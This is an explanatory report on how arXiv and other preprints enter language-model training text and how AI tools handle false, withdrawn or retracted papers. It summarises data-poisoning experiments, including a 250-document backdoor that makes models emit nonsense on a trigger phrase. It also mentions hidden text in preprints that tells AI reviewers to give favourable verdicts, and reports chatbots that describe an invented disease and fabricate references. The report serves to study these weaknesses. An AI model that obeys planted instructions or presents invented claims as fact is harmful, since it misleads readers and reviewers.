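In 2020, a volunteer research group called EleutherAI was collecting preprints to train language models on. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) describes the resulting dataset, which has 825 gibibytes of English text from 22 sources, including 56 gibibytes from arXiv (a gibibyte is slightly more than a gigabyte). The group included arXiv because it hoped to get high-quality text and mathematical knowledge, and because it thought a model that could write LaTeX, the typesetting language of most physicists and mathematicians, would help researchers. Papers with wrong results serve these purposes almost as well as papers with correct ones.

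Later developers had similar reasons. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, says the developers used arXiv mainly because its source files preserve mathematical notation.

### How much arXiv text the recipes contain

Several developers have published what went into their training text. Meta did so for its first model in *LLaMA* (2023). Together AI and several universities then rebuilt that text from Meta's description and released it, as Weber, Fu and colleagues (2024) recount in *RedPajama*. Stability AI listed its sources in the *Stable LM 2 1.6B Technical Report* (2024). For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) used only text in the public domain or under an open licence. Olmo 3 was trained on Dolma 3.

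Developers usually measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each recipe, the table shows how much arXiv text was available, how many times the model was trained on it, and what share of the training text it made up.

| Training text | arXiv text available | Times read | Share of training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile, 2020 | 56 GiB | 2 | 8.96% |
| *LLaMA*, 2023 | 92 GB | 1.06 | 2.5% |
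| RedPajama-V1, 2023 | 28 billion tokens | Left to the user | 2.3% |
| Stable LM 2, 2024 | About 21 billion tokens | 0.75 | 0.79% |
| Common Pile, 2025 | 19.5 GB | 6 | 2.93% |
| Dolma 3, 2025 | 21.4 billion tokens | 2.4 | 0.86% |

arXiv's share has fallen since 2020 mainly because developers have added so much text from the web. The amount has not fallen. LLaMA's 2.5 percent came to about 35 billion tokens in a training run of 1.4 trillion, and Dolma 3's 0.86 percent comes to 50.8 billion out of 5.93 trillion.

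A source's share of the training text depends on its size and on how often developers repeat it. They upweight a source when they repeat it more often than its size alone would warrant. After filtering, arXiv papers made up 19.5 of the Common Pile's 1,838 gigabytes, or 1.1 percent. Developers trained the model on these papers six times, which brought them to 117 gigabytes. They also repeated many other sources, so the total grew to 3,997 gigabytes and arXiv's share rose to 2.9 percent, almost three times its share by size alone.

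The same model trained only once on articles from PubMed Central, the US government's archive of biomedical papers. For the final stage of training, Kandpal and colleagues kept only the sources they rated highly. They left out PubMed Central and raised arXiv's share to 6.5 percent.

"The Common Pile v0.1" describes how its sources were weighted for training a language model. For each large source, the researchers trained a small model on that source alone and tested it on general knowledge and reasoning. They gave more weight to sources whose models scored well, without checking whether the papers were right. Under their size rule, arXiv's openly licensed papers were too few for this test. The researchers assumed that such small sources were of high quality and repeated them six times in the main model's training.

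The Olmo 3 team used a more elaborate method, training many tiny models on different mixtures, scoring each on a set of benchmarks, and using the scores to predict the best mixture. They limited any source to roughly four to seven repeats. A source that helps models learn notation or exam knowledge can raise these scores, but a false claim in one paper is very unlikely to affect them noticeably.

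Some developers did not upweight arXiv. LLaMA was trained on its arXiv text about once, and Stable LM 2 on only three quarters of its own.

These figures understate how much preprint text models are trained on, because they cover only papers taken from arXiv's source files. Dolma 3 draws another 13.6 percent of its text from scientific PDFs, which its crawler collected from academic websites and paper repositories up to December 2024. The Common Pile draws 27 percent from peS2o, a collection of open-access papers. Its published statistics sort these papers by licence and field (2.4 million are in medicine) but do not separate preprints from reviewed articles, so nobody can calculate the total share of preprints from them.

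### What closed developers disclose

In February 2023, Meta listed the seven sources of LLaMA's training text and the share of each. *Llama 2*, published five months later, mentions only "a new mix of data from publicly available sources" and says that the developers repeated the "most factual sources" more often to increase the model's knowledge and reduce false statements. It does not name those sources, so outsiders cannot check whether arXiv was one of them. If it was, Meta gave unreviewed papers extra weight because it considered them factual.

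Weber and colleagues found that most reports on leading models gave few or no details of their training text, and the *Stable LM 2 1.6B Technical Report* also notes that such reports often leave out the data sources and how they were weighted. European law now requires developers to publish a summary of what they trained on, but the detailed recipes still come from open projects. Closed developers probably use arXiv too, since it is large and easy to copy. It is not known how much of it they use, how recent their copies are, or whether they remove withdrawn papers.

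### From arXiv to plain text

A preprint goes through several steps between the server and the model, and it can lose information about its status at each one.

The first step in turning preprints into training text is to download them. arXiv asks authors who write in LaTeX to upload their source files. In *Hidden Secrets in the arXiv*, Pennekamp, Lohmöller and colleagues (2026) found these files for 93 percent of its papers. arXiv bundles them into large archives on Amazon's storage service, where anyone can copy them by paying for the data transfer. For *You Have Been LaTeXpOsEd*, Dubniczky, Borsos and colleagues (2025) downloaded 100,000 papers this way for $37.

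A person who opens a paper on arXiv's website sees its version history and any withdrawal notice. The source files contain what the author uploaded, which normally includes neither. The bulk archives also hold only one version of each paper, although more than a million papers have several. Pennekamp and colleagues had to mark withdrawn papers in a separate step, for which they were in contact with arXiv. A developer could do the same, but the published descriptions of how The Pile, RedPajama and the Common Pile processed arXiv papers don't mention it.

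Developers then convert the papers to plain text. Gao and colleagues used a program that turns LaTeX into simpler formatting and discarded every paper that caused an error. They ended up with 1,264,405 papers, about three quarters of arXiv's papers at the time. Meta's developers deleted everything before a paper's first section, along with the bibliography and the comments that authors leave in their files, and the RedPajama team did much the same. The deleted opening usually contains the title, authors' names, date and abstract, and would also contain any remark that the work was preliminary or under review. The claims in the body remain, without the list of references that a reader would use to check them.

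The Common Pile converts papers through a web-page format and may keep more of the opening. Kandpal and colleagues also added the abstracts of about 2.5 million arXiv papers, because arXiv releases abstracts for any use, whatever the full paper's licence.

PDFs from other servers need different software, which reads the text off each page. If a server prints "not peer reviewed" on the PDF, the notice may remain in the text unless the software discards it as a page header. A link to the later journal article is less likely to remain in Dolma 3, because its developers removed web addresses from the PDFs' text.

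Developers then filter out unsuitable text. For arXiv papers, Kandpal and colleagues checked that the text was in English and replaced email addresses, phone numbers and similar details with placeholders. They filtered some other sources for quality or offensive language, but not arXiv. The Olmo 3 team removed PDFs that contained spam or private information, or that were mostly tables or numbers. These filters remove bank statements and garbled scans, but not a fluent paper with an invented result. Neither team lists a filter for peer review, withdrawal or retraction.

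Removing duplicates matters most for preprints that a journal later published. In the Common Pile, two documents count as duplicates if they share more than 90 percent of their 20-word sequences. Changing one word alters up to 20 of these sequences, so two versions count as different documents if about one word in every 200 has changed, evenly spread. Most papers probably change at least that much between preprint and journal, so a corpus that collects both versions will usually keep both. The model then learns from the first draft and the corrected article, with no label showing which is which. If the versions are nearly identical, the software drops one, possibly the reviewed one.

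The copy can also be old. Dolma 3's arXiv text ends in April 2023. It comes from a mathematics collection called Proof-Pile-2, which took it from RedPajama. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the arXiv text for the earlier OLMo 2 also came from RedPajama. *SwaFlow* (November 2026) trained new models on Dolma 3 with the same arXiv text at the same 0.86 percent weight. If an author withdrew a paper in May 2023, a model trained on that text three and a half years later could still learn from the paper, because the text doesn't record the withdrawal. But the text also doesn't include false papers posted to arXiv since April 2023.

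### Which servers the corpora leave out

The common training corpora for language models include most of arXiv's full texts but typically leave out papers from bioRxiv, medRxiv, ChemRxiv and three social science servers. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, asked researchers to rate hypotheses that language models had generated from the puzzles in the researchers' own preprints. A model that had read a paper in training might repeat the paper's hypothesis, so the team excluded arXiv and used 121,640 papers from the other six servers.

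They attribute the difference to file formats and permissions. arXiv supplies source files in bulk, while servers such as ChemRxiv, PsyArXiv and SocArXiv mostly offer PDFs, which are harder to convert. Dubniczky and colleagues list SSRN and Preprints.org as PDF-only too. Licences on these servers are also more complicated, and bioRxiv and medRxiv restrict automated crawling. That restriction also affects corpora built from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies most of the text in many training datasets.

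The first reason has become weaker. The Olmo 3 team ended up with 108 million usable PDFs after conversion and filtering, so the format is no longer a serious obstacle for a well-funded developer. Permission still matters to developers who respect it, such as the Olmo 3 team, which obeyed websites' instructions to crawlers. But licences alone can't explain why arXiv is included and the others are not. Only about one arXiv paper in eight met the Common Pile's licence rules, and The Pile's developers had downloaded the source files of every arXiv paper, whatever its licence.

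Bao and colleagues also checked for overlap directly. In their supplement, they report searching for 8,000 papers from 2024 (8,000 paragraphs, according to their methods section) in a sample of Dolma, a three-trillion-token forerunner of Dolma 3. They counted a paragraph as a match if more than half of its ten-word sequences appeared in the sample. Only four paragraphs matched, and all four consisted of common phrases.

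This check has two weaknesses. The sample held 10 billion tokens, about a third of one percent of the corpus, so a random sample of that size would have included only about 27 of the 8,000 papers even if Dolma had contained them all. Timing is a bigger problem. *Dolma* (2024), which describes the corpus, dates from February 2024, so most papers from that year probably came too late to be included. The source lists for The Pile, LLaMA, RedPajama and the Common Pile are better evidence. All four include arXiv, and none includes bioRxiv or medRxiv.

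One exception is the biology training corpus described in *TheBioCollection* (2026), which includes papers from PubMed, bioRxiv and medRxiv to give models general scientific knowledge. Developers of specialised medical or biological models have reason to include such papers too, so the gap between servers may shrink.

Openly published training recipes show that models learn from arXiv, but Bao and colleagues put 73 percent of arXiv's papers in computing, mathematics, statistics and electronic engineering. Medical preprints can reach a model in other ways. An author may post a copy on a university website, PubMed Central has held some preprints since 2020, and news stories repeat what preprints claim. For example, web crawlers could collect the many news articles about the withdrawn HIV paper even if they never visited bioRxiv. None of this shows how many medical preprints a given chatbot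 has learned from.

### How much false text changes a model

The share of preprints in training data matters more if a few false papers among billions of documents can change what a model writes. Two experiments from 2025 tested how little false or harmful text is enough to do this. Researchers call it data poisoning when someone deliberately places text where a model will train on it to change the model's output.

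In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Nature Medicine, 2025), Daniel Alber and colleagues replaced a small share of the text in The Pile with articles containing medical misinformation and trained models from scratch on the result. Clinicians then judged the models' writing without knowing which model had produced it. In one test, vaccine misinformation made up one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001 percent, equivalent to about 2,000 short articles. The resulting 4-billion-parameter model's harmful output was 4.8 percent higher than that of a model trained on clean text.

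The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the standard tests of medical knowledge, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the problem. Alber and colleagues caught 91.9 percent of the harmful content by comparing a model's output with a database of established medical relationships.

An increase of 4.8 percent is modest, and the models were far smaller than those behind commercial chatbots. The false articles in that test also all concerned one subject. Mistaken preprints would ordinarily cover thousands of subjects and often err in opposite directions, so their errors would add up less.

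*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports the other experiment, by researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to make a model produce nonsense whenever it was given a certain phrase. A hundred documents did not work reliably, but 250 worked at every size. For the largest model, 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 percent of its training text.

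In this experiment, the number of poisoned documents mattered and their percentage of the training text hardly did. Many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage, which would make larger models harder to poison. The behaviour tested, producing nonsense, was simple, and the models wrote normally when the phrase was absent. The researchers do not know whether the pattern holds for much larger models or for more complicated behaviour, and they did not test whether 250 documents could make a model accept a false statement.

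Chatbots are trained further after they have learned from the corpus, which might undo the effect of some false claims in it. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues poisoned 0.1 percent of the training text, a hundred times the smallest share that Alber's team used. Three of the four effects they tried survived the further training, including a shift in what the models presented as true or preferable. Further training is therefore not a dependable remedy, but the study doesn't show whether the effects of much smaller doses of false claims would survive it.

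### Two papers in a trillion tokens

Suppose someone posts two false papers of 5,000 tokens each, and a developer includes both in a corpus of one trillion tokens. The papers would make up 0.000001 percent of the corpus, a thousandth of the smallest share that Alber's team tested. That share, 0.001 percent, would be ten million tokens, or 2,000 papers of the same length.

Upweighting reduces the gap but does not close it. If training repeats arXiv papers six times, as it did with the Common Pile, the two papers count for 60,000 tokens, and it would take about 333 papers to reach 0.001 percent. Fewer papers would also be needed if the amount of false text matters more than its share, as the Anthropic experiment might suggest. Alber's team used one million tokens of misinformation, equal to 200 papers of 5,000 tokens each. By any of these measures, two papers about vaccines would be very unlikely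 to change what a model writes about vaccines.

A language model learns which words tend to follow which others. If a corpus contains a million passages about vaccines and a hundred of them are false, the false ones make up 0.01 percent of the training text on the subject, and the rest push the model's predictions toward accurate statements. But if an invented word, such as the name of a disease that does not exist, appears only in two false papers, the corpus contains no accurate text about it to counter them. The effect of false text probably depends on its share of the text on the same subject, which for the invented word stays at 100 percent however much text on other subjects is added.

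This may also help explain why 250 documents were enough for both small and large models in the Anthropic experiment. The phrase that triggered the nonsense was rare, so even a large amount of ordinary text gave the models little evidence about what should follow it.

A model may still fail to learn the word, because it can retain almost nothing from text it is trained on only a few times. In the Anthropic experiment, a hundred documents were not reliably enough, even though little other text competed with them. Neither of the 2025 experiments tested an invented term that appears in only two papers. Repetition would help. The developer might train the model on each paper six times, and the word would appear more often in the training text if bloggers, reporters or other scientists had used it before the developer collected that text. Without such repetition, a chatbot that describes an invented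 disease in detail has more likely found the papers by searching the web than learned about them in training.

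## An invented disease and other tests of how AI tools use preprints, 2024 to 2026

In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, made up an eye disease called bixonimania and put it on the web to see whether chatbots would repeat it, which they did. Two chatbots were already describing the disease before she had posted either of her preprints. After Chris Stokel-Walker reported the experiment in Nature on 7 April 2026, people began to cite it as proof that false preprints get into AI answers, though the dates do not quite support that.

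### Inventing bixonimania

Osmanovic Thunström got the idea for the hoax from teaching. In a Scientific American podcast interview, *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she recalls that few of her students, most of them in health subjects, knew where language models get their text. She wanted a traceable case that would show how a stray mention of a condition becomes a full-blown disease in a chatbot's answers. She expected the text to reach chatbots through Common Crawl, the public web archive, so she planned the hoax around what she thought would look credible there: a university, a named researcher and mentions of the disease's name in several places.

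Bixonimania supposedly gave people sore, itchy eyes and pink or darkened eyelids after too much blue light from screens. The name alone should have puzzled a doctor, because "mania" is a psychiatric term. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, the team published two blog posts on Medium and two papers on Preprints.org. One paper described a machine-learning tool for detecting the disease, and the other described a randomised trial of blue light.

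The team filled the papers with jokes. The lead author, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, whose name means roughly "lying loser", was listed as working at Asteria Horizon University in Nova City, California. Neither the university nor the city exists. The trial's title included the phrase "r-BS design", and its methods section stated that the whole paper and its 50 participants were made up. The authors thanked a professor at Starfleet Academy for the use of a lab aboard the USS Enterprise, and listed among their funders the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation, for its work in "advanced trickery".

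Anyone who read as far as the methods would have known that bixonimania was invented. A screener who checked only scope and plagiarism might have missed it, because the papers were on a medical subject and nobody had written about the disease before.

Osmanovic Thunström says she consulted physicians, patients and others to make the experiment as harmless as possible. Dark eyelids were a sensible choice, since few people would be seriously harmed by believing they had a mild cosmetic complaint. Still, the papers stayed on a public server for almost two years, and their other readers had not agreed to take part.

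### The first answers came before the preprints

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-March 2024 | Blog posts about bixonimania appear on Medium |
| 13 April 2024 | Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini describe the disease as real |
| 26 April 2024 | Preprints.org posts the paper on machine learning |
| 6 May 2024 | Preprints.org posts the paper on the blue-light trial |
| 27 November 2024 | The medical journal Cureus publishes an article that cites the trial |
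| 30 March 2026 | Cureus retracts the article |
| 7 April 2026 | Nature publishes its report |
| 10 April 2026 | Preprints.org removes both papers |

Copilot described bixonimania as "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Gemini attributed it to "excessive exposure to blue light". In the same month, OpenAI's ChatGPT was telling users whether their symptoms might be bixonimania. Some of the prompts named the disease, while others mentioned only discoloured eyelids and blue light.

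It matters a good deal whether a user names a disease or only describes symptoms. Naming a disease implies that it exists, and a chatbot may accept that premise. When Osmanovic Thunström described only the symptoms, chatbots suggested conjunctivitis and allergies first. She then ruled out the usual explanations and said that she spent a lot of time at a screen and was thinking of buying blue-light glasses. The chatbots next suggested ordinary darkening of the skin, and finally bixonimania. A real patient with sore eyes would probably have stopped asking after the first few sensible suggestions.

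The preprints cannot have caused the answers of 13 April, because the earlier one was posted 13 days later. Each chatbot could have searched the web for the word and found the blog posts, or found nothing and made up a plausible answer. Unless the person asking had mentioned light, Gemini's answer looks more like the result of a search, because nothing in the word "bixonimania" suggests light. Copilot's answer could describe almost any rare disease.

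Training is a much less likely cause. Common Crawl would have had to collect the posts, and a developer would have had to process the text, train a model on it and release that model, all within four weeks. The dose experiments on training text suggest that a couple of blog posts would have little effect on a model. Osmanovic Thunström says the chatbots picked up the blogs "immediately", which fits search far better than the route through Common Crawl that she set out to demonstrate.

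Copilot and Gemini would therefore have given the same answers on 13 April if Preprints.org had refused both papers. The papers may well have influenced later answers. Osmanovic Thunström says that chatbots used them too, which surprised her. She thinks of preprints as academia's "tabloids" and had expected some kind of filter to keep them out of medical answers. When a chatbot gives the title of a false paper as its source, the paper has obviously reached it somehow. But the published accounts do not include a log of the sources behind each answer, so it is impossible to work out how much the papers added to the effect of the blog posts.

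By the time Nature's report appeared, some of the chatbots had begun to express doubts about the disease, and afterwards several gave corrected answers. These corrections are weak evidence that the models had become better at judging research, because any tool with web search could now find the Nature article calling the disease a fake, and soon an encyclopedia entry as well. For the same reason, researchers can no longer use bixonimania to test newer models. In its reply, *Preprints in the Age of AI*, Preprints.org called the concerns legitimate and noted that many AI tools do not clearly distinguish between types of source.

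### The citation in Cureus

The preprints' clearest effect was on people. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024) reported on 250 patients with dark circles under their eyes at a hospital in Haryana, India. It appeared in Cureus, a peer-reviewed journal owned by Springer Nature. Its discussion described bixonimania as "an emerging form" of the condition linked to blue light and added that research into the mechanism was under way. The article cited the preprint of 6 May, and its reference list gives the preprint's full title, including "r-BS design".

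The study's measurements do not depend on this sentence, but it is easy to see why the authors included it. Patients with mild darkening spent about three hours a day at a screen, and those with severe darkening spent more than six and a half. A disease caused by blue light offered an explanation. A false paper probably has the best chance of being cited when it fills a gap in an author's argument.

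Cureus retracted the article 16 months after publishing it. According to the notice (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026, *Retraction*), the journal's editorial staff lost confidence in the article because it contained three irrelevant references, one of them to a "fictitious disease". The authors disagreed with the decision. The retraction came eight days before Nature's report, so a journalist's enquiries may have prompted it.

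All of this could have happened without an AI tool. It is unclear from the notice whether the authors found the preprint through a chatbot or through an ordinary search for blue light and dark circles. Osmanovic Thunström believes that the citation made chatbots' answers more confident, because a peer-reviewed journal now mentioned the disease. This is plausible, but she does not describe comparing answers from before and after November 2024.

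Peter Suber, a long-standing advocate of open access to research, drew a different lesson from the case in a series of posts on the social network Mastodon. He thinks that testing AI tools with papers full of jokes is too easy, "shooting fish in a barrel", and that people might also have done badly if the papers had contained no jokes. He guesses that 20, 40 or 60 out of a hundred human readers might have believed such papers at first. The Cureus article supports him, since its three authors and the journal's reviewers failed to catch the invented disease despite the jokes. Suber thinks it is more useful to ask how AI tools should treat an unreviewed paper that gives no sign of being false. Researchers train their students to doubt, but they do not usually suspect an author or a server of deliberately spreading false information, and he would not want them to become too trusting or too suspicious.

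### What a controlled version would need

The bixonimania experiment worked as a demonstration, which is what its inventor wanted for her students. Researchers would need a comparison to measure a preprint's effect.

The researchers would start with several invented diseases, because a single name may be unusually easy or hard for chatbots to recognize as fake. They would publish nothing about some of the names, to measure how often chatbots describe a nonexistent disease just because someone asks about it. Nobody measured this rate for bixonimania, so it can't be subtracted from those results. For other names, the researchers would publish either a blog post or a preprint with the same wording, but not both. If chatbots repeated the preprint version more often, the difference would be the effect of the preprint. Another group of preprints could carry a prominent notice that no specialist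 had reviewed them, to test whether such notices make chatbots repeat the claims less often.

The papers would contain no jokes. The researchers would have to ask the same questions about every disease, both before and after publication. They would repeat each question many times, since chatbots often answer the same question differently, and record the exact model, whether it had web access and which pages it opened. With web access off, any answer that matched the invented details would have to come from training.

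Posting papers about a dozen plausible but false diseases on public servers would be hard to defend, and some would end up in articles like the one in Cureus. Researchers can avoid most of this harm by keeping the papers in a private collection and having the AI tool search it instead of the web. The test would lose some realism, because it would not show how a commercial search engine ranks a preprint against a hospital's website, but it would still show what a model does with a false preprint after retrieving it.

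### False advice in hospital notes and on Reddit

Mahmud Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York came closer to such a test in a study that The Lancet Digital Health published in February 2026. They gave language models medical text containing a false statement and checked whether the models accepted it. According to *Medical False Statements*, by Fabio Dennstädt, they tested 20 models with more than 3.4 million queries. (Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, the press release, gives lower figures of nine models and more than a million prompts.)

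The false statements came from three sources. Doctors added one piece of bad advice to each of a set of real hospital discharge notes, for instance that a patient bleeding from an inflamed gullet should drink cold milk to soothe it. They also chose 140 health myths from social media, mainly Reddit, and wrote 300 short clinical scenarios. The models received every item with a neutral question asking them to identify anything medically wrong, and then again with ten kinds of bad argument attached, such as a claim that many people agreed.

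With the neutral question, the models accepted 46.1 percent of the false advice in discharge notes and 8.9 percent of the myths from Reddit. The overall figure was about 32 percent, according to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026). Eyal Klang, who co-led the study, concluded that for these models, how a claim is written matters more than whether it is correct.

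If this is right, models would be more likely to accept a false claim from a preprint, which looks like a reviewed article, than from a blog post. But the comparison between hospital notes and Reddit does not isolate the style of writing, because the two sets contained different claims. Many web articles debunk popular health myths like those in the Reddit set, so models have had many chances to learn that they are false. Hardly anyone had written about the advice that the doctors made up for the discharge notes, and some of it was close enough to sensible that a careful person might not have objected. Models also accepted few of the false statements in the doctors' own scenarios, although those were in clinical language too.

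The added arguments make a fairer test, because the claim stays the same while the wording around it changes. Acceptance fell by almost 20 percentage points on average when the researchers added that many people supported a statement, but rose when they added that an experienced senior clinician had confirmed it. So a mark of authority does seem to make models more likely to accept false claims, even if the gap between 46.1 and 8.9 percent overstates how much. The neutral question also asked the models to look for fabrications. People who ask a chatbot to summarise a paper don't usually do that, so the models might have accepted more false claims in ordinary use.

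OpenAI's GPT-4o accepted 10.6 percent of all the false statements, and Google's small Gemma-3-4b-it accepted more than 60 percent. Some models trained specially for medicine did worse than general ones. One medical model, MediPhi, accepted none, but only because it refused to answer in almost every case. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted over 45 percent on average, while those with more than 30 billion usually accepted less than 25 percent.

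The size and age of the models limit how far these figures apply at the end of 2026. GPT-4o dates from 2024, Llama-3 and Gemma are about as old, and their developers have since released much stronger models. The 32 percent average also gives small models, which few people use, as much weight as large ones. For both reasons, it would be unwise to quote it as the error rate of a current chatbot. The finding about authority is more likely to last, but it also needs to be repeated on newer models. None of the texts in the study was a preprint.

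### Asking models about preprints directly

Some of the 2025 fellows of ASAPbio, a non-profit organisation that promotes preprints in the life sciences, asked four language models to describe the strengths and weaknesses of preprints. They also gave the models six preprints and their peer-reviewed versions and asked them to compare the quality and rigour of the two. The *Data Supplement for Interim Findings from an Investigation into LLM Responses* (2026), which ASAPbio released on 26 March, contains the models' responses, the list of papers and the fellows' scores. When Suber described the project that spring, the fellows had published results for the general questions but had not yet analysed the comparisons.

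The general questions are the less informative half of the project. A model trained on thousands of articles about scientific publishing can easily write that preprints are fast and unreviewed, but it may still present a preprint's findings as fact in its next answer.

The comparisons are more relevant, but six pairs are very few, and a result in either direction would be difficult to interpret. If the models rate the journal versions higher, the cause could be real improvements to the paper or simply the journal's name. Studies from the pandemic found that most papers changed little between preprint and journal, so the name would often be the main difference. A cleaner design would give a model the same text twice, labelled once as a preprint and once as a journal article, so that any difference in its ratings would come from the label.

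Suber has asked whether an AI tool that finds both preprints and reviewed articles on a research question gives them equal weight and, if not, how it accounts for the difference. Neither half of the project answers this related question. The answer would be more informative about everyday use than a model's opinion of preprints in general.

### Retracted papers in AI answers

Researchers have done far more tests with retracted journal articles than with preprints. These tests are relevant because a retracted article poses the same difficulty as a withdrawn preprint, in that the text is unchanged and the warning appears elsewhere. A retraction is also a much stronger warning than a lack of peer review, so a tool that misses retractions is unlikely to check carefully whether a paper was reviewed.

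| Test | Tools | Papers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thelwall, Lehtisaari and Katsirea (2025), *Does ChatGPT ignore article retractions and other reliability concerns?* | ChatGPT 4o-mini | 217 retracted or doubtful | No mention of the problem in 6,510 reports |
| Thelwall (2026), *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* | GPT OSS 120B, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek R1 70B, all offline | 161 retracted | Recognised 29, 25 and 19 |
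| MIT Technology Review (2025), excerpted by beSpacific | Elicit, Perplexity, Ai2 ScholarQA | 21 retracted | Referred to 5, 11 and 17 |

Mike Thelwall, an information scientist at the University of Sheffield, worked on the first two. In 2025 his team asked ChatGPT to judge the quality of each paper 30 times, without hinting that anything might be wrong. None of the reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. Thelwall told Retraction Watch (*AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*) that ChatGPT had also classified some retracted papers as high quality and reported some of their findings as true.

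That left open whether the model had information about the retractions but didn't mention it, or had none. For the 2026 study, Thelwall therefore gave three openly downloadable models, with no web access, the titles and abstracts of retracted papers and asked whether a journal had retracted each one. He chose papers that had attracted a lot of attention online and that journals had retracted at least nine months before the models' training text ended. Under these favourable conditions, the best model recognised 18 percent of the retractions.

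The three models tended to recognise the same papers. All three identified 14 and all three missed 125. If their answers had been unrelated, fewer than one paper would be expected to be identified by all three. So the models had learned about a few retractions in training, probably because news stories had repeated them often. Even when the models recognised a retraction, they usually got the details wrong. Gemma 3, for example, correctly identified a paper on superconductivity as retracted but attributed the retraction to data fabrication. The journal's notice gave other reasons, including doubts about the electrical measurements and an inaccurate account of where the materials came from.

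Thelwall also gave the models the full text of more than 34,000 articles that journals had not retracted. The models wrongly called an article retracted in only 55 cases, or 0.11 percent of the usable answers, though almost half of all answers were missing or in the wrong format.

That collection accidentally included three retracted articles, each with "RETRACTED" at the start of its title. The models gave the right answer in eight of nine attempts. Nine attempts are too few for a reliable rate, but the contrast with 12 to 18 percent is large. These models generally identified a retraction when the title they were given stated it, but not when they had to rely on their training. The published descriptions of how training text is prepared do not mention adding such a notice to withdrawn preprints.

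Thelwall also tested whether models could spot bad papers from their contents, without notices. He asked them whether articles from eight ordinary journals contained clear errors of method. Gemma 3 reported clear errors in at least 97 percent of the articles from every journal, and DeepSeek R1 in between 58 and 86 percent. Thelwall checked the claims for 30 articles and found only two that seemed plausible and possibly serious. A model that flags errors in almost every paper cannot pick out the false ones. Stronger models may now do much better, and this is the result in his study that most needs repeating.

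Thelwall's findings do not apply to chatbots that search the web, which could look up a paper's status. In 2025 such tools often included retracted papers in their answers. The MIT Technology Review test that June used questions based on 21 retracted papers from an earlier study, in which GPT-4o had drawn on five of them. The test covered tools made or marketed for research, and one of these, Ai2 ScholarQA, still referred to 17 of the papers. In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, the librarian Aaron Tay describes a smaller trial of eight tools, including the "deep research" modes of OpenAI, Gemini and Perplexity. He turned the title of one well-known retracted paper into a question, and the tools found and summarised the paper.

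The questions in both trials came from the retracted papers themselves, which made the tools as likely as possible to find those papers. The trials therefore do not show how often an ordinary user would come across a retracted paper. Referring to one is also harmless if the answer includes a warning.

This failure should be the easiest of those in these tests to fix, because Retraction Watch keeps a list of retracted papers and a developer can check each source against it before the tool writes an answer. Results from mid-2025 may therefore be out of date for any tool whose developer has added that check. Withdrawn preprints are harder to catch this way, since even Europe PMC does not require servers to supply a preprint's withdrawal status. Tay also points out that a user may upload a PDF saved before the retraction, and a tool that works only from that file will miss the retraction even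 if it is on a list.

### Errors that pass between authors and AI tools

The Cureus article suggests how a false claim might gain credibility. An AI tool cites a false preprint, an author using the tool copies the reference into an article, and a journal publishes it. The next tool to search the subject then finds the claim in a peer-reviewed source. In the bixonimania case, only the citation of the preprint in a journal article is documented. The other steps are plausible given how widely authors now use AI. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) cites an estimate that 89 percent of biomedical papers published at the end of 2025 showed signs of AI-assisted writing.

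Journals already print references that appear to come from language models. Researchers audited the open-access articles in PubMed Central and flagged thousands of references they suspected were fabricated. The titles and authors looked plausible but did not exist, and the identifiers led to unrelated papers. In one article on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references were fabricated. The audit could not show which models had produced them, so the same researchers then asked 26 models to supply references for passages of biomedical text.

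Chatbots used by the public have had the same weakness. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* describes a February 2025 test of five chatbots, with 250 questions on subjects such as cancer, vaccines and nutrition. Their references were on average 40 percent complete, and no chatbot produced a fully accurate list. The researchers wrote the questions to draw out bad answers, so the figure of one half in the title probably overstates how often people got problematic answers in normal use. Newer chatbots have also replaced the ones they tested.

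A false preprint is harder to detect than a fabricated reference, which is fairly easy to catch because the paper does not exist. The bixonimania trial had a title, a list of authors, a date and a working web address on a recognised server, so software that checks whether references are real would have passed it. Somebody had to read the paper, which apparently did not happen before Cureus published the article. Osmanovic Thunström hopes that reviewers elsewhere caught the disease in other manuscripts and stopped them, but rejected manuscripts leave no public record.

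Some authors have also put text in their preprints that is invisible to human readers and instructs AI reviewers to give a favourable verdict.

None of these tests counted how many of the sources that AI tools cite are preprints, or how many of those preprints later turned out to be wrong. Starting such a count would be fairly simple. Researchers could ask the main tools a few thousand ordinary health questions, discard the references that do not exist, and record whether each remaining source was a preprint, whether a journal had since published it and whether the answer mentioned its status. But they would need to repeat the count whenever developers changed a model or its search engine, and follow the preprints for several years to learn which were wrong.

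## The surge of AI-written submissions and the new limits, 2025 to 2026

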